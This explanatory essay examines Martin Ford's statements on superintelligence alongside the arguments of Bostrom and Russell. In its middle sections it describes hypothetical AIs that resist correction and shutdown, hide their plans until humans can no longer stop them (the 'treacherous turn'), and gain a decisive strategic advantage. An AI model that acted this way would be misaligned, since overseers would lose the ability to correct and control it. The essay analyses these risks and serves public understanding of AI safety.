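# Martin Ford on superintelligence and existential risk from AI

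## Martin Ford's work and the argument that superintelligence is dangerous

Martin Ford is an American futurist and author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, particularly how they will affect employment. He explains AI to the public in books, newspaper articles and talks. According to his website, he has a degree in computer engineering from the University of Michigan and a graduate business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded a software company in Silicon Valley.

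Ford's first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), describes an economy in which machines take so many jobs that too few people earn the wages to buy what businesses sell. *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a bestseller that Ford revised for a new edition in 2026, extends the case to white-collar work. Ford argues that as AI becomes able to do nearly any routine, predictable task, inequality will rise and some groups of workers may lose their jobs altogether. As a remedy, Ford favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford interviewed 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs about jobs, risks and the future of AI, and found that they disagreed sharply on nearly everything. *Rule of the Robots* (2021) presents AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread through every industry, much as electricity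 did. The three later books also discuss machines smarter than people, though jobs remain Ford's main subject.

### The vocabulary

Narrow AI does specific tasks and has no general ability to think or learn across subjects. A system trained on millions of labelled scans to detect tumours cannot use that skill to translate a sentence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Ford uses the term more or less as a synonym for "human-level AI" and gives HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a fictional example. He also links it to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, told Ford that only a difficult version of the test would do, with experts questioning the machine for an hour or so, because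 a machine could pass an easier one with canned answers and tricks.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next easier. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control.

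The singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change too fast to follow, which most writers link to superintelligence. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the term. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) avoids it because he thinks people have used it in too many senses and with too many utopian overtones. He writes of an intelligence explosion instead.

The control problem, which Ford also calls the "alignment problem", is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people still does what people want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or depression from which humanity recovers does not qualify. Job loss, inequality, weapons, cyberattacks, bias and deepfakes, the near-term harms that Ford puts first, generally do not qualify either. When Ford suggested in 2018 that the risks of narrow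 AI were probably significant but not existential, Bostrom agreed.

### Bostrom's argument

Ford interviewed Bostrom for *Architects of Intelligence* specifically to give the control problem a fair hearing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the fullest statement of the worry that Ford's books discuss. Brundage (2015) observes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that before Bostrom's book, the subject had mostly been confined to conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books.

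Bostrom first argues that machines could surpass human intelligence, perhaps soon after matching it. Fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation separated early humans from the other apes, and those changes brought abstract thought and the accumulation of culture. It would be odd if the level evolution reached in humans were the upper limit. A digital mind would also have advantages over any brain, since engineers could copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, and his argument does not depend on it.

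*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that greater intelligence need not come with the good aims that would make it reassuring. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and more or less any level of that skill could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, after axes at right angles on a graph. For example, a machine could plan brilliantly with the sole aim of calculating the decimals of pi.

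Bostrom rejects the objection that such a clever machine would see that its aim is pointless, or that harming people is wrong. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan perfectly well, and the thesis concerns only planning. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might lack the ability to grasp them and still plan better than everyone.

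However, the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and it implies nothing about which minds engineers will build. Bostrom therefore adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would probably be easier to give a machine than a human-like set of values. Experience with real systems could support or undermine this engineering claim.

Bostrom next argues that very different final goals lead to similar behaviour along the way, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. If someone switches off the machine that calculates pi, it calculates no more decimals, so staying on serves its goal even if it places no value on survival itself. More computers, better technology and greater intelligence would all yield more decimals. Humans might interfere with this plan, and they are also made of matter that the machine could use. A modest goal may not prevent the problem. A machine with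 the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking used up nothing that mattered to the goal.

Ford asked Bostrom why a superintelligence could not change its goals, since people do so all the time. Bostrom replied that it would be able to, but would judge the change by the goal it had at that moment, and by that standard a future self with a different goal would nearly always do worse. This is the reason to expect such a machine to resist correction as well as disconnection. Bostrom acknowledged that an AI at roughly the human level might accidentally scramble its own goals while trying to improve itself.

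None of this need be fatal if people have time to notice a mistake and repair it. The last part of the argument is that they might not. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" that goes into raising it, and R is the "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. While human engineers do the work, O depends mainly on their number and skill. Once the system does most of the work itself, O grows with I. If O = cI, where c is constant, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If each advance is harder than the one before, so that R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear. In the fast case, a single project could get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014),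 a philosophy blog, lists this first-mover claim as one of three theses that the case for doom depends on, along with orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

It is also the premise most open to doubt of the three. Brundage's otherwise admiring review collects several objections to it. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between the money spent on a technology and how fast it then improves, which weakens the link between O and growth. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, suggested in 2015 that AI research might run into exponentially growing complexity, in which case R would climb steeply. These objections do not rule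 out a fast rise, but they mean that the premise needs its own evidence. The speed matters because a slow rise would leave the mismatch of goals in place but give people a chance to find it.

Careful testing could fail to provide that chance, as Bostrom shows with an example in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book. Engineers build an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the system can do this only in the ways they intended, by giving helpful answers, having a delightful manner and earning money. Each increase in capability pleases the sponsor more, and each round of tests seems to confirm that smarter systems are safer. Then the system becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably. Its goal has not changed, and it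 has no malice. The engineers wrote down something slightly different from what they meant, and the difference did not show while the system was weak. If people could still stop the system, it would better achieve its goal by hiding the plan until they no longer could. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". His more famous example, in which an AI that runs a paperclip factory ends up converting the planet into paperclips, has the same structure.

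The philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructed Bostrom's argument premise by premise in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017). In his reconstruction, the argument concludes that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, meaning a plausible outcome if nobody prevents it. When Bostrom's book appeared, the Oxford Martin School (2014), to which he belonged, stressed the one advantage he grants humanity: people get to make the first move.

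### Possibility, timing and attention

Someone can accept every step of this argument and still think that there are better things to worry about. Ford's views are easier to follow if we separate whether superintelligence is possible, when it might come, and how much public attention it deserves now. In his books, he broadly accepts that it is possible, places it decades away, and considers near-term harms more deserving of public attention. A reader who confuses these questions can easily mistake him for a sceptic in some passages and an alarmist in others.

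After Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's concerns, a number of commentators tried to debunk them by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage objected that even if highly intelligent systems were decades away, keeping them safe might be hard enough to justify serious research immediately. Bostrom was cautious about dates. He noted that forecasters had been predicting human-level machines within about twenty years ever since the 1940s. From surveys of experts, he concluded only that there was a fairly sizeable chance of such machines arriving by the middle of this century, and some chance of them arriving much earlier or much later.

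Attention from researchers and attention from politicians also have to be considered separately, because the two groups can do different things with it. Bostrom, the leading advocate of taking the risk seriously, told Ford in 2018 that safety research could use more people and money. But when asked whether presidential candidates should be talking about superintelligence, he said "Not really", since it was not yet clear what anyone would want governments to do. Someone can therefore think Bostrom's argument is sound and still put superintelligence low on the public agenda, as Ford's books do.

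### Telling Ford's view from the interviewees'

*Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's best-known work on AGI, is a collection of interviews, so most of the words in it are other people's. Ford held the conversations between February and August 2018. Staff at the publisher, Packt, transcribed and edited them, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text. Ford describes the author's role as mainly arranging and conducting the interviews. The answers are therefore good evidence of what Bostrom, Bengio and the others thought in 2018, but no evidence of what Ford thought. The remark at the head of one chapter that an AGI would not "hate or resent us" is Bostrom's. The average date of 2099 that the book gives for human-level AI is the mean of 18 interviewees' guesses and does not include a guess from Ford.

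The sources for Ford's own view are the introduction and glossary of that book, Ford's other books and articles, and the interviews in which Ford answered the questions. Even the introduction requires care, because Ford uses the words "My own view" to introduce a forecast about inequality and unemployment, while the passage on autonomous weapons reports what "many people" in the AI community believe.

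The questions in the interviews are harder to classify. Many are prompts, like the one about presidential candidates, and show little more than what interested Ford. Others contain an assertion. Ford expressed a worry to Bostrom that people discuss what "we" want from a machine as though humanity had one set of values, and added that it might "matter quite a lot" where the first machine intelligence is developed. That is Ford's opinion, even if Packt's editors helped word it. But when Ford asked the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson about a "concern expressed by people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" that AI could get away from us, he was describing their concern, and the question doesn't show whether he shared it.

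## Rise of the Robots and Ford's statements from 2015 to 2019

### Superintelligence in a book about jobs

*Rise of the Robots* (Ford, 2015) covers superintelligence in the ninth of its ten chapters, "Super-Intelligence and the Singularity", which fills 20 of the book's 280 or so pages. Earlier chapters deal with white-collar work, universities, health care and consumer spending, and the last is titled "Toward a New Economic Paradigm". In the introduction, Ford sets out the case for the whole book without mentioning machines smarter than people. He fears a "perfect storm" in which inequality, unemployment from automation and climate change arrive together and make each other worse.

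Ford's thesis about jobs requires only narrow AI, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible could accept everything in the introduction. He considers a job at risk if another person could learn to do it by studying a detailed record of everything the worker has done, because an algorithm may someday learn it from the same record. He gives the example of radiologists, who train for at least thirteen years after high school to interpret medical images, a task at which computers were rapidly improving.

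Ford's thesis, like the idea of the singularity, relies on exponential growth in computing power. Ford asks the reader to imagine driving at 5 miles per hour and doubling the speed every minute. After 27 doublings, roughly the number that computing power had gone through since the first integrated circuit in 1958, the car would be going 671 million miles per hour. Believers in the singularity expect this growth to carry machines past human intelligence, while Ford uses it to argue that the job market will see surprises. He can consistently accept exponential growth and doubt the singularity, because faster chips alone do not produce a machine that can think across subjects.

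*When Robots Run the Show*, a sceptical review of the book in Truthdig, finds that Ford "clearly harbors misgivings" about Ray Kurzweil's techno-optimism, but the reviewer wanted him to go further. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1972 that computers can compute but are not conscious, and that this limits what they can do. John Searle later accused Kurzweil of ignoring the distinction between computation and consciousness, and the reviewer complains that Ford never draws it either. The omission does little to weaken Ford's thesis about jobs, since a program can write up a baseball game without experiencing anything. Drawing the distinction also wouldn't remove the danger that Bostrom describes, which requires only a machine that plans well.

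When Ford spoke about that danger in 2015, he attributed the warning to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He did not mention Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. *Martin Ford*, Athenarium's reading list for *Rise of the Robots*, includes James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about AI and "the end of the human era". The list also has articles on economics and inequality, so it may be based on the works Ford cites, but it doesn't show what he thought of Barrat's argument.

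### Hawking's warning

In *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, an interview for *National Geographic*, Worrall (2015) quoted Hawking's remark that AI could end the human race and suggested that this was surely "sci-fi". Ford agreed that it was "definitely science fiction". He then said that Hawking and Musk might have a point "in the very long term", but that, judging by what people working in AI had told him, nothing like it was close. Since he allowed that they might have a point, he must have meant by "science fiction" that the danger was remote, not that it was impossible. He was also picking up the interviewer's phrase, and he soon used it again for contrast, saying that the loss of jobs to narrow AI "is not science fiction and is happening already".

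In the same interview, Ford called himself a pessimist about the near term and an optimist about the long term. The bad future he described was economic. His extreme example was a homeless person with a smartphone who can go to Starbucks and enjoy everything on the internet. The good future depended on a universal basic income.

Ford explained the argument for an intelligence explosion later that year in Beijing, when Tian and Mahajan (2015) asked him in *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?* how smart software could get. He called this "the open question". Many people in the field, he said, believed that someone would eventually build a machine as smart as a human, and that it would then inevitably outgrow people and leave them "second rate entities on this planet". This time Ford himself brought up Hawking, as one of the "very smart prominent people" who saw an existential threat.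 Ford considered it "one possible outcome" that he did not think was close but that could happen further in the future.

This sounds much more open than "definitely science fiction", but Ford's position is the same in both interviews. He thinks the danger is possible and a long way off. The difference in tone probably comes from the questions, since Worrall invited Ford to dismiss Hawking, while Tian and Mahajan asked an open question about what machines might become. Short quotations from either interview can therefore mislead.

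The subject came up again on July 5, 2016, when Ford took part in a public conversation about automation at the White House with Denis McDonough, President Obama's chief of staff, and Robin Chase, a co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar. According to Ford, the topics included unemployment, basic income and "even the potential threat of superintelligent AI". The word "even" suggests that he found the last topic surprising for the occasion. His account does not record who raised it or what anyone, including Ford, said about it.

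### The singularity interview of 2018

Ford made his most dismissive statement of these years in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity*, an interview published in the consulting firm Roland Berger's magazine in March 2018. He was conducting the conversations for *Architects of Intelligence* at the time. Asked whether he took the concept of the singularity seriously, he said not especially, and added, "I don't spend much time worrying about the singularity." He thought that a period on "the nearly vertical portion of the exponential curve" was "certainly possible" but not inevitable. He was "very skeptical" of many ideas that go with the singularity, especially the faith that advances in medicine will let people live more or less forever.

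The interviewer had not asked about the control problem, so this answer does not show what Ford thought of Bostrom's argument. The singularity and the control problem are separate issues, because a singularity might go well if the machines behind it did what people wanted, and people could lose control of a superintelligent machine even if progress were quite gradual. Ford's doubts about Kurzweil's hope of living forever have no bearing on Bostrom's fears.

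When the interviewer asked what his real concerns were, Ford began with employment. He thought specialised AI and robotics could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, from fast food workers to radiologists. He went on to privacy, the ethics of autonomous systems in policing and war, and the risk that criminals or hostile states would hack systems that run on AI, but he did not mention loss of control. He described the concerns he listed as "very real, practical concerns" that did not depend on "science fiction, AI or the singularity". "AI" makes little sense in that手 list, and Ford probably meant AGI.

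Ford also thought that AI might lead to a "perhaps even utopian" future. He quoted with approval DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's ambition to solve AI and then use it to solve everything else. But he thought instability and a political backlash might prevent this future if inequality and unemployment went unaddressed. He therefore had a reason to put jobs first even if superintelligence was possible and dangerous, since people who lost out early might stop the technology before its largest benefits arrived.

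### The introduction to Architects of Intelligence

In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford discusses the control problem directly. He begins his survey of the risks with cyberattacks, a threat he says "is already becoming evident", and then takes up bias in machine learning, which he also considers immediate. He turns next to fully autonomous weapons, which more than 160 AI companies and 2,400 researchers pledged in July 2018 never to develop. He discusses the alignment problem last, calling it a "much more futuristic and speculative danger".

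The list is chronological, from harms that had already begun to one that might be far off. "Futuristic" and "speculative" describe how distant and uncertain a danger is, and such a danger can still be the worst on the list. Ford does not compare the risks by how much damage they could do.

Ford is more critical of the people who had made the warnings famous. He writes that press coverage of AI mixed careful analysis with hype and what one might call "outright fear-mongering", and that none of the prominent public figures who had commented were "actual AI experts". He singles out Musk for "especially extreme rhetoric", such as the claim that AI research is "summoning the demon". He places Hawking, whose warning he had treated with some respect in 2015, among the "less volatile individuals" who had also issued dire warnings. He exempts Bostrom from this criticism and credits him with "a careful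 argument".

Ford tried to counter the hype by asking the people who build AI, because they know more about the technology than virtually anyone else. He had also relied on their views in 2015, when he told Worrall that the danger was not close. Their views are good evidence about the state of the technology but weaker evidence about the distant future, since building a system and forecasting the field are different skills. Ford himself warns that nobody can predict the future.

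The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2020) reports in *Book Review* that the conversations in Ford's book typically closed with questions about when human-level AI would arrive and whether a superintelligent system might break free of human control. Raschka found the latter worry "a bit silly" and thought that privacy violations, deepfakes and fake news deserved concern instead. Ford gives similar priority to near-term harms, but he thought the control question serious enough to raise throughout a 500-page book.

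### Ford's questions to Bostrom

Several of the doubts Ford raised with Bostrom make the danger look larger. After Bostrom explained why a superintelligence would keep its goals, Ford pointed out that AI research borrows ideas from neuroscience and that the human brain suffers from all kinds of disorders. He asked how anyone could know that machines would not have something comparable. Bostrom conceded the point for machines near the human level.

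Ford also doubted that countries would cooperate. He asked about China reaching AGI first and repeated his view that the developers' values matter. Bostrom thought that the developers' competence and their opportunity to be careful mattered more. He wanted the leading group to be able to pause for six months or even a couple of years to check its system before making it superhuman, which a close rival would make difficult. Ford replied that if a self-improving system could give its owner a lead that rivals could not close, there was a "huge incentive" for this kind of race.

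Bostrom proposed a credible commitment to use the technology for everyone's good, so that even the losers of the race could expect to benefit tremendously. Ford replied that humanity's record on international coordination "isn't that great" and that cheating on an AI agreement sounded harder to detect than cheating on a ban on chemical weapons. Bostrom accepted that AI would be harder in some respects, but argued that it could create abundance, which makes agreement easier than when countries compete for scarce resources. Ford raised a similar coordination problem with Bryan Johnson, whose company Kernel develops brain interfaces, when they discussed what would happen if such technology fell into the wrong hands.

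Ford was more sceptical about how much public attention superintelligence should get. He asked whether Musk's claim that superintelligence was a bigger threat than North Korea could make things worse, and later whether Musk's influence might cause hype or draw uninformed people into the discussion. Bostrom agreed that premature talk of an arms race could push aside people urging caution, but thought the publicity had done good so far, because it had allowed researchers to publish on a subject that people used to dismiss as science fiction.

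Ford and Bostrom came closest to open disagreement over climate change. Bostrom did not count it as a central existential risk, partly because many people already worked on it and partly because he found it hard to see how a few degrees of warming could cause human extinction. Ford asked whether this meant that advanced AI was the more significant risk and that society was spending its money wrongly. "That sounds like a very controversial view," Ford said. Bostrom was ranking existential risks, whereas Ford had written in 2015 about dangers that could ruin many lives within decades, including climate change. By that standard, climate change ranks near the top even if humanity is certain to survive it. Ford had also told Worrall that automation would make climate change harder to address, because people who fear for their jobs have little attention left for a slow-moving threat.

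Ford also asked Bostrom whether consciousness would emerge automatically from intelligence or was an entirely independent phenomenon, a distinction the Truthdig reviewer had found missing from Ford's earlier book. After Bostrom answered, Ford suggested that the risks "run both ways", since people might enslave a conscious machine or make it suffer, and observed that no equivalent of the Turing test exists for consciousness.

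Ford never told Bostrom how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and he did not challenge the claim that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have goals that conflict with human values. This does not show that he agreed with the claim, since he had invited Bostrom to give the concern a fair hearing.

### When the interviewees expected AGI

For his poll on AGI, Ford asked each of the 23 interviewees for the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Eighteen answered, and most asked him to keep their guesses anonymous. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The mean was 2099 and the median was about 2093, so the late average was not due to a few extreme answers. Four people named a year up to 2040, five named a year between 2068 and 2088, five named either 2098 or 2118, and four named 2168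 or later.

The guesses support Ford's description of the survey as "very informal". Ten of the 18 fall exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years after 2018, which suggests that people were choosing round numbers. Ford points out that most other surveys produced dates between about 2040 and 2050. Those surveys usually had many more participants, though some may have included people from outside AI research. His own group was small and elite, and he selected it himself.

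The poll also did not measure the size of the danger. Ford asked interviewees for the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not, but he did not ask how likely it was to arrive sooner or to turn out badly. Somebody who answered 2099 may still have seen a real chance of AGI by 2050. Ford summed up the group as seeing AGI at least 50 years away and perhaps 100 or more, and advised readers who hoped to see a thinking machine to "eat your vegetables". This summary shows that he took the interviewees' guesses as a reason to expect a long wait.

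Ford reported on the same conversations in *When Will Science Achieve AI*, an article for the magazine *Luckbox*. It seems to date from 2019, since it puts Kurzweil's date of 2029 ten years away. Ford wrote that most of the researchers either dismissed the existential danger outright or thought AGI too far off for anyone to make headway on the problem. The second view is about when research can be useful, so people who hold it may still think the danger is real. Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed with both groups and called for immediate investment in research on controllable superintelligence. Nearly everyone stressed dangers that would arrive long before AGI, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, bias, and threats to privacy and democracy.

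Ford also wrote that the arrival of AGI "would almost certainly soon lead to superintelligence", which could perhaps bring an existential threat if people lost control of it. In Beijing four years earlier, he had described the step from human-level machines to far smarter ones as other people's belief. Now he asserted it himself, leaving the arrival of AGI and people's ability to control what followed as the main uncertainties.

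## Rule of the Robots: a real risk, but decades away

### Why Ford expected a long wait

Ford's next book, *Rule of the Robots*, came out in September 2021. He had told Roland Berger in 2018 that he spent little time worrying about the singularity, and in the new book he also places AGI far in the future. In *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Garbarino (2022) reports that most of the experts Ford surveyed thought AGI was at least 50 years away. Clegg's (2021) review puts the most likely wait at 80 years or more and welcomes the book as a corrective to "something close to hysteria" about AI taking over the world. Both figures are consistent with Ford's poll for *Architects of Intelligence*.

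Ford also drew on those interviews for opinions about the danger. According to a reader's review of *Rule of the Robots* on Goodreads, he quotes Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and Baidu. Ng compared worrying about an existential threat from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before the first astronauts have set off.

Ford also had his own technical argument about deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which layers of simple artificial neurons learn from large amounts of data. He writes that progress in the 2010s came mainly from "scaling", or running bigger networks on faster computers with more data. He thought this source of progress was "beginning to sputter out", partly because of the cost. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power behind leading AI projects was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than a tenfold rise each year. Jerome Pesenti,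 Facebook's vice president of AI, said in 2019 that the cost of top experiments was also rising tenfold a year and might already be in seven figures. At that rate it would reach nine figures in two years, which Pesenti thought nobody could afford.

Even if companies could pay, Ford doubted that scaling would produce understanding. Researchers at Vicarious, a small robotics company, had examined how DeepMind's famous Atari-playing system handled Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When they shifted the paddle a few pixels up the screen, the system could no longer play at a superhuman level, and only complete retraining would have restored its ability. Ford concluded that the system had no concept of the paddle as an object. Some researchers hoped that such concepts would emerge in larger networks with more data, but he considered this "very unlikely" and expected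 that more fundamental innovations would have to come first.

The Breakout test is good evidence about a system trained on one fixed screen layout, but weaker evidence about the case in dispute, a much larger network that learns from varied material. Ford also expected an "idea explosion" in AI once researchers could no longer rely on scaling. If he was right about that, the innovations he thought AGI required might not take very long.

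### Star Trek and The Matrix

The book ends with two possible futures that Ford takes from science fiction. In the *Star Trek* future, technology has ended poverty, cured most diseases and dealt with environmental problems. Most people don't have traditional jobs, but they are educated and have rewarding things to do. Ford names the other future after *The Matrix*, a film in which intelligent machines keep humanity inside a simulated world.

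Ford fears that people who see no way to get ahead in an unequal economy will withdraw into virtual reality and video games, which AI will make ever more attractive, or into drugs. The Goodreads reviewer who quotes Ng describes the result as a "balkanized" society, in which a privileged elite stays in the real world and most other people do not. Because Ford named this future after *The Matrix*, it is easily misunderstood. Garbarino's review describes it as one in which machines enslave most of humanity, as they do in the film. "That's not what I'm referring to," Ford said of the enslavement in *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, an interview that FUTURES Podcast released on February 14, 2022.

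Narrow AI is enough to bring about this future. The people who withdraw do so by choice, and nobody loses control of a superintelligent machine. The scenario extends Ford's earlier thesis about jobs by a few decades. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the damage were permanent, and Ford thinks a basic income and other policies can prevent it.

Ford told The Irish Times, in *Artificial intelligence*, that the dystopia was "the default, if we don't intervene", though he expected the future to fall somewhere between his two scenarios. He called himself an optimist, partly because Andrew Yang's presidential campaign had drawn attention to basic income in the United States.

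### The argument for putting near-term harms first

Ford made his fullest statement about superintelligence in the FUTURES Podcast interview. The host, Luke Robert Mason, suggested that Elon Musk's warnings made advanced AI seem more imminent than it was. Ford agreed that Musk had been "over the top" but would not dismiss the worry. He said that a machine vastly smarter than any human might someday exist, and that people might lose control of it. Even without malice, it might act in ways nobody could anticipate and cause unintended harm. He called this "a legitimate concern" and thought it good that Bostrom and others were working on it. But he thought such a machine was at least decades away, perhaps 50 or 100 years, and that the public had more pressing things to think about.

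His reasoning can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. People could lose control of a superintelligent machine, which could then do great harm without malice.
2. Such a machine is at least decades away.
3. Near-term harms have already begun or will become important within a couple of years.
4. Specialists are already working on the control problem.
5. If the public concentrates on the distant danger, it will neglect the near-term harms.
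6. Therefore, the public should concentrate on near-term harms and leave superintelligence mainly to specialists.

Ford gives little support for the first premise. People might still be able to switch off and repair a machine that harms them in ways they did not foresee. Stuart Russell supplies the missing support in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article in which he argues, like Bostrom, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would stop people from switching it off. Rodney Brooks, who gave the latest date in Ford's poll, objects that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the machine may understand them perfectly well, but if its objective leaves out something that people value, it will not treat the loss of that thing as a problem.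 This answers Brooks, though it does not show that engineers will build such machines. Russell's reply is enough to support Ford's claim, which is only that people "might" lose control.

Ford's claim that superintelligence is decades away "at a minimum" is bolder than it sounds. Four of the 18 people who answered his poll thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, only 18 years after the podcast. Ford was entitled to side with the majority, but "at a minimum" implies that the minority must be wrong. By 2026, progress in AI had made the minority's dates look much more reasonable.

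The near-term harms are far less in doubt. Ford could point to hiring software that was biased by race or gender and to racial bias in systems that American courts used. In 2019 the Indiana State Police identified a gunman within 20 minutes by running a witness's video through Clearview AI's facial recognition, although the man had no previous arrest and no driving licence. Ford thought the development of fully autonomous weapons "a near certainty". He illustrated the danger with *Slaughterbots*, a short film by Russell's team about drone swarms that hunt down politicians, and pointed out that such weapons could be "no more intelligent than an iPhone". Job losses are the most disputed item on his list. Clegg finds him a little too pessimistic about them, because automation has tended to shift and expand work in the past.

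However, the philosopher Huw Price objects to setting existential risk aside in favour of immediate problems. He mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough guide, Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that a danger to the whole species should be at least that unlikely. Nobody could honestly claim to be confident that the risk from superintelligence is that low.

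Ford never proposed to ignore the danger, so Price's principle does not refute him. But it means that distance in time alone cannot justify the low priority he gives the danger. His argument also requires that capable people are already working on the problem, so that the public can safely focus on other things.

### Whether specialists are enough

Russell's article contains the best-known reply to people who think superintelligence is too distant to worry about. He argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the control problem takes 60 years to solve, the work should have started ten years ago. Since nobody knows how long the solution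 will take, even Ford's longest estimate is no reason to delay.

Ford could reply that Russell's objection applies to someone who would leave the problem to a later generation, as Ng's joke about Mars suggests, whereas he wanted specialists to work on it at once. He mentioned to Mason that there was "a whole institute" at Oxford for such problems. Bostrom, the leading specialist, had given some support to this division of labour when he told Ford in 2018 that presidential candidates did not really need to discuss superintelligence.

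But the reply works only if the specialists are doing enough, and Russell thought they were not. In 2019 he wrote that, as far as he knew, the great minds of the day had not yet begun the "hard thinking" that the subject deserved, and that much effort had gone into denial instead. He also said that companies and governments were pouring resources into more capable AI with very little thought about what would happen if they succeeded. He turned Ng's comparison around by likening this to moving the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. In his asteroid example, the world responds with an emergency project, and a project that large would need public money. It is hard to see how specialists could get that money for a problem that the public had been advised to leave alone.

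### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Ford, like many critics of existential-risk warnings, claimed that distant worries draw attention away from present ones, but he offered no evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

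Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

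The existential headlines did affect their readers. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If Ford is right about distraction, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The estimated effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
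|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses that some chance findings were likely, so they also calculated significance with a correction for multiple tests. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in June. Of the effects in the table, only the February rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. In the June experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future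 Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Ford could answer that he meant the attention of newspapers and legislatures, which have limited pages and days. Months of debate about extinction might crowd out a bill on facial recognition even if every voter stayed worried about the technology. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not rule this out, because they measured what individuals believed just after reading a few headlines. But this is a different claim from the one about public concern, and Ford gave no evidence for it either.

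Ford has better support for talking to the public about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. An author who wants people to demand action on AI therefore has good reason to start with jobs. The result also makes it less plausible that talk of existential risk distracts people from other causes, since it moves so few of them.

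### How much depends on the timeline

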